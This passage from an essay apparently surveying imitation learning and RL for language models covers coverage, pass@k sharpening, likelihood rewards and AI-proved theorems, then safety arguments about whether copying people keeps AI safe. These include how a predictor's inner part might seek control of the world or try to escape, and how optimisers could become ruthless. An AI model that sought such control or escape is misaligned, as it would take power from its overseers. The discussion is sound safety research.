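They attribute the improvement to larger datasets covering rare solution methods more often. In a simplified transformer with K solution methods, they prove that SFT generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the data, but is right at most half the time on methods that make up less than 1/K. RL generalises to all K methods. The theorem fits the experiments only loosely, because it concerns a method's share of the data, while a larger dataset mainly increases the number of examples. The RL result depends on a pretrained model that already associates every clue in a question with the right answer.

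"SFT memorises" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though narrow demonstrations do seem to teach narrow behaviour. RL partly avoids this problem because it has the model generate varied data and uses the reward to sort it, but the model must already be able to produce some outputs worth rewarding.

### Coverage in the pretrained model

For language models, coverage means the probability that the pretrained model already gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a *coverage profile*:

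Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from a good policy π, and π̂ is the pretrained model. The ratio resembles the one in concentrability, but the profile measures how often the ratio is large rather than its maximum. Lower values are better, despite the name.

The profile predicts how well *Best-of-N* works, where the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that, with on the order of N samples, the shortfall compared with π is of the same order as Cov_N. Suppose each question has one right answer. One model gives that answer a probability of 5% on every question. Another gives it 99% on nine questions out of ten and one in a million on the tenth. With 100 tries per question, the first model finds the right answer to 99.4% of the questions and the second to about 90%.

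*Cross-entropy*, the usual measure of pretraining, ranks these models the other way round. It is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, which is 3.0 for the first model and 1.4 for the second. A model can have a good average even if it has almost no chance of answering a few of the questions correctly. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse during training while the match to the data, measured by KL divergence, kept improving.

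They also prove that maximising likelihood tends to produce good coverage, and does so faster than it lowers cross-entropy. The proof assumes that the model class can represent the distribution behind the training text. The text must also contain good answers. If the text gives a right answer 10% of the time, and the model's coverage profile relative to the text is ε at N/10, the error on the task at N is about 10ε.

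Imitation can be useful even if most of the experts are wrong, as long as the clone's samples cover the right answers. If 5% of writers answer each question correctly, an exact clone is also right 5% of the time. With 100 samples and a reliable checker to pick among them, it is right 99.4% of the time, whereas a majority vote may pick a common mistake. The clone with the checker therefore beats the average writer, and it also beats the best writer if a different 5% know the answer to each question. The information about which answers are right comes from the checker.

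How much coverage RL needs is less clear. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a success. Standard RL learns nothing from the other groups, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes giving the model extra guidance on problems it can't yet solve. But training on easier problems first can also raise the model's chance of solving harder ones.

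### Does RL extend the model's abilities or sharpen them?

Researchers study this question with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, it has only made existing solutions more likely, which is called *sharpening*. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the current dispute by reporting that base models could already produce the reasoning seen in their RL-trained versions. It also reported that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during RL, while copying a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

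Several results from 2026 support this view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and maths problems. Yang divided the gains into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model seemed to solve, 3.5% held up on closer examination. However, the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so RL may have had less to add.

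Factual recall shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models did as well in one or two attempts after RL as they had in 16 or 32 before it, but the gap between the models before and after RL had narrowed considerably by 256 attempts.

Other experiments found larger changes. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, the usual steps did not fit within that limit. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, while the RL model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The RL model had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule turns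 "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a".

Cloning the model's own successful attempts worked less well. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. Cloning the successes teaches the shortcut, whereas GRPO discourages it because it is more common in the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the cloned model produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. They found a similar advantage for RL over its starting model when they trained a pretrained language model to simplify logic circuits.

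This contradicts Yang less than it seems to. The hard string problems are hard because the ordinary solution doesn't fit within the limit, so Yang would probably count much of that improvement as finishing. Whether a shorter method is a new ability or a better use of an old one depends partly on definitions.

*AuXSpec* (2026) gives an example from a practical task, writing formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems, while the SFT model it was trained from solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed and failed on only one that the SFT model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after RL than with 16 before. This is weaker evidence, because sharpening could also produce a large gain at 16 attempts.

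The order of training may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when RL followed SFT on the same questions. When RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it improved results at both one and 32 attempts. The proposed explanation is that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, so the model had less to discover through RL.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports a position in between. On 120 competition problems, RL raised a model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The original model recovered 90.5% of that gain when it wrote the answers but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. It could therefore make most of the token choices without RL. But sharpening its probabilities didn't consistently produce the same gain, so RL seems to have taught it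 a small number of important decisions.

These experiments can't show that a solution was impossible before RL, because a model with a one in 100,000 chance of success would still fail all of 1,024 attempts 99% of the time. Rare solutions can also become common in stages. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 10% of the time will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the related point that success may depend on which component skills the model has and whether it can combine them. If so, the pretrained model needs to have the component skills, and RL may be able to teach it to combine them.

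### Getting a reward from demonstration text

Where no checker exists, the demonstrations themselves can supply the reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let a model write its reasoning z and then reward it according to how likely this makes the reference answer a* to the question p:

R = log π(a* | p, z)

The demonstrations need to include only the answer, not the reasoning. The logarithm matters for long answers because their probabilities are too small to learn from directly. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole answer is below 10⁻³⁰, while its logarithm is about −69.

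On maths problems with short answers, this reward worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. On long answers with no automatic check, it only matched SFT, and the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. This fits the difference between learned and checkable rewards. A short reference answer to a maths problem is effectively a checker, but a long reference answer is only one of many good answers, and the reward still favours agreement with that one.

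This is related to inverse RL but doesn't infer a general reward that explains the expert's choices. Swamy and colleagues cite other work in which inverse RL on demonstration text outperformed SFT. They also show that this benefit isn't guaranteed. One method treats each human text as better than one the model has just written. In the method's simplest form, the model's texts have no effect on average, so the expected updates are exactly those of SFT.

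### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

By late 2026, systems that began by imitating human text had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows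 that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

No human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so on that problem Claude went beyond the best experts it had learned from. But the developers had also trained both systems with rewards, and both used extensive search. Alpöge also describes guiding Claude's approach until it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proofs therefore don't show what imitation alone can do. Giving a purely pretrained model the same proof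 checker and number of attempts would help separate the effect of reward training, but it would still test imitation together with search.

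## Whether copying people keeps an AI system safe

The limit on an imitator's performance is a drawback when the goal is to outperform the expert, but some AI safety researchers see it as an advantage. A learner that copies a person's policy exactly causes every outcome as often as that person would, so it does no harm that the person wouldn't have done in its place.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a system that imitates its user a copycat in the post *Against mimicry*. He says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he adds that most approaches to controlling AI have to keep a system behaving as intended while it grows more capable, whereas with imitation the hard part is getting the best performance out of it. *Mimicry and meeting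 halfway* considers adversarial training, where the learner tries to fool a classifier that tries to tell it apart from a person. Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely with this method because the learner never optimises for effects on the outside world.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards imitating people well.

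Copying people seems to provide some safety, but even a perfect copy can do a lot of harm. If a person would commit a serious fraud in one task in a million, a system that copies that person through a billion tasks would commit about 1,000 frauds. The historical evidence also covers only positions that people have held. Nobody has worked as a million copies at once, so there are no demonstrations of what a person would do in that position.

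### A guarantee for rare events

Log-loss cloning already provides a limited safety guarantee. If the learner matches a deterministic expert in all but a fraction p of runs, the probability of any event is at most p higher under the learner than under the expert. In the earlier example with 1,000 recordings, p was 1.8%, which is tolerable for late parcels but not for catastrophes. Reducing p to one in a million would take about 18 million recordings.

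Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, looked for a guarantee aimed at events the expert makes very unlikely. They also dropped the usual assumption that the learner can start again after each run, since a driver with only one car can't. Their learner works like this:

1. It starts with a list of candidate policies for the expert, gives each a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the expert act.
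2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the expert to choose.

Suppose one kept candidate turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while another turns left 70% of the time and right 30%. The learner turns left with probability 70%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. It asks less often as the candidates come to agree.

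If the expert's true policy is among the kept candidates, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the expert is to take it. Including the times the learner asks the expert, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the expert's, where θ is the probability of asking. If a candidate predicts well for years and then gives a bizarre action a high probability, the learner is still unlikely to take that action, because the true policy gives it a low probability.

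To state the theorem, let p be the probability that the expert, acting alone, would cause some bad event within t steps. Let A be the number of actions and w the starting weight of the true policy, and define

K = [ t² × A × (24/w + 12) / α³ ]^(1/3) and u = K / (3p^(1/3))

The probability that the learner causes the event while the true policy stays among the kept candidates is then at most

[ K / (3 log(u / log(1 + u))) ]³

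This goes to zero as p does, but slowly, because it depends on p only through a logarithm. The learner may also drop the true policy at some point, with probability at most α/w, and the bound doesn't cover what happens after that.

The constants are so large that, even in a generous case with two actions, 100 steps, a starting weight w of 1/2 for the true policy and α = 0.005, the bound is below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^−9,230. The guarantee also allows a probability of up to 1% for something the expert would never do, since α/w is 0.01. A smaller α reduces that figure but makes K larger.

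The method does much better in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues. The expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million candidates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the expert for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem's limit on asking is very loose here. If all candidates start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10^50.

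The result shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible without restarts, but it doesn't yet provide one for any realistic system. It also requires the true policy to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues say is infeasible in many contexts. For example, if a driver responds to hand gestures and no candidate takes gestures into account, the candidates may all agree on the wrong action. The learner then won't ask, because it asks only when they disagree.

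### When an exact copy is impossible

Christiano gave up on simple copying for a related reason. In *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is about 3 if the robot always fails, but infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which nobody demonstrated.

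Inverse RL has the same weakness. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Abbeel and Ng's method may then reward collecting stars above all else, and the learner may end up with very few points even if it could have matched the person's score.

To fix this, Christiano proposes that the person still achieve the goal but try to look like the learner to the classifier, for example by leaving the stars alone. This requires a way of doing the task that both the person and the learner can manage, and there may be none. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, this method can't teach the learner to move at all.

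Compounding error is a problem even when an exact copy is possible in principle. A clone that drifts into states nobody demonstrated no longer behaves like a person, so people being mostly harmless is no guide to what it will do there. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having the learner ask the expert, who must stay available but is needed less and less often.

### Predicting people can take more than human ability

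A system has to predict a person before it can imitate them, and Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the ability this prediction can require isn't limited to human level. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor the product. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment has seen the results, while the model has to predict them. Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress who can convincingly play someone's mistakes without being equally error-prone herself.

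This matters for safety because of how people use these models. A perfect predictor that wrote whole lists by itself would produce lists like the ones people write. But if a user starts the list with a product that nobody has factored, the model will continue with the factors, which no person could do from the same starting point. The text so far leaves out what its writer knew, so predicting what a person would write next can mean predicting someone who already had the answer.

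Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and real models may fall far short of that. One reviewer complained that his post moves from a fact about the training task to a claim about what the models are. The reviewer also thought the question no longer mattered much in practice by 2024, because developers had added other kinds of training. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise treats prediction as a description of the task, and argues that people are predictors in the same sense.

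Another worry is that good prediction might require part of the system to have goals of its own. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky, predicting well involves deciding what to pay attention to, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world makes most goals easier to reach, so the part that directs attention would try to gain it.

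They reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, and that its job ends when the prediction is finished. All its past experience fits a picture of the world in which its choices affect nothing else. That picture is also simpler than one in which its choices affect the Earth, so the part has no reason to try to escape. I find this fairly persuasive for a system that only learns to predict recorded text. But the argument is about what training is likely to produce, and it is weaker once developers also reward a system for the results of its actions, because its choices then have visible effects outside the calculation.

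### Will anyone settle for a capped system?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) accepts much of the case for imitation. In Byrnes's view, an AI can do impressive things either by searching for actions that achieve its goals, which tends to make it ruthless, or by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes the competence of language models largely to imitation.

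Byrnes is pessimistic because copying people limits what an AI system can do, so he expects the safe systems to be replaced. If language models stay close to human data, companies will look for a method that can go further, since the market for AI that can invent new sciences and industries is vast. If someone finds a way to push language models far beyond the data, Byrnes expects it to work only by selecting for results, which would no longer be the safe method.

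To support this, Byrnes imagines shutting millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Over a similar span, people built up science from nothing. Byrnes claims that the models' errors would pile up unless they chose which new ideas to keep by their results. Over time, selecting by results would dilute what the models had learned from people.

One commenter objected that a perfect imitation of people would include their ability to invent. People also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, and a model might copy both traits. Byrnes doubts that a model can copy people's ability to learn. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he predicts that a model trained on no linear algebra couldn't build on the subject from textbooks in its context, because its weights wouldn't change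 as it read. Nobody had tested this prediction. Others replied that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, so it doesn't have to understand everything in one pass.

The proofs of late 2026 are evidence against the idea that language models must stay near their training data. They don't refute Byrnes, because the reward training and search used to produce them are roughly the second route Byrnes describes.

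Christiano responds to the competitive problem by improving the expert. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, the learner imitates a person who has AI assistants, then becomes an assistant for the next round. In principle, repeating this can produce learners well above human level. But the learner now resembles a person with assistants, and those assistants are themselves imperfect copies. If a person uses ten assistants on a task and each independently has a 1% chance of departing from what its own expert would do, about 10% of tasks will contain at least one departure. The person may catch some of these, but the next learner copies the rest.

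### How much resemblance does a gain cost?

Christiano distinguishes two ways to learn from an expert. A *conservative* learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every goal in some large class, which in effect forces it to imitate the expert closely. A *liberal* learner works out what the expert wants and pursues that, possibly by very different means. Other approaches fall between these two, and a simple measure shows what each gives up.

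Let C be the largest ratio of a run's probability under the learner to its probability under the expert. An event with probability p under the expert then has probability at most Cp under the learner. If no reward is negative, the learner's return is also at most C times the expert's. A learner that doubles the expert's return must therefore make at least one kind of run at least twice as likely, which loosens the bound on harmful events. This trade-off is quite mild, since C could in principle be as low as 2.

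| Learner | Improvement | Largest possible C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | none | 1 |
| Courier's robot that never leaves the main road | from 5.4 to 6 | 1.11 |
| Best of 100 samples, picked by a reliable checker | from 5% right to 99.4% | 100 |
| RL on a reward between 0 and 1, with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 | depends on the reward | about 22,000 |
| Courier's robot that takes the shortcut | from 5.4 to 10, or down to −5 | no limit |

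The robot that stays on the road improves by a factor of 6/5.4 = 1.11, the largest improvement possible for its C. Best-of-100 draws all its samples from the copy, so it can make an answer at most 100 times as likely as the copy does. In the fourth row, the best policy raises the probability of one answer relative to another by a factor of at most e^10.

Removing random slips reduces resemblance to the expert only slightly when the slips are rare. An expert who slips in 1% of steps gets through 100 steps cleanly in 37% of runs, so always driving cleanly gives a C of 2.7. Voting can reduce resemblance far more. If the most popular chess move has 40% of the support in each position, always playing it for 40 moves makes that sequence about 8 × 10^15 times as likely as it is in human play. Many players would choose each individual move, but perhaps nobody would ever play the whole game.

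A learner that optimises a reward it has inferred isn't limited to what the expert does unless someone imposes that limit, and it tends to choose actions for which the inferred reward is most wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the expert never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason not to do it.

A low C doesn't make a learner safe if the expert is dangerous. Syed and Schapire's learner was safer than the bad driver it learned from only because it was programmed to treat collisions as bad. Departing from human behaviour also matters less when a system's actions can only have limited effects. Byrnes, for example, is happy to have ruthless optimisers play chess or design chips.
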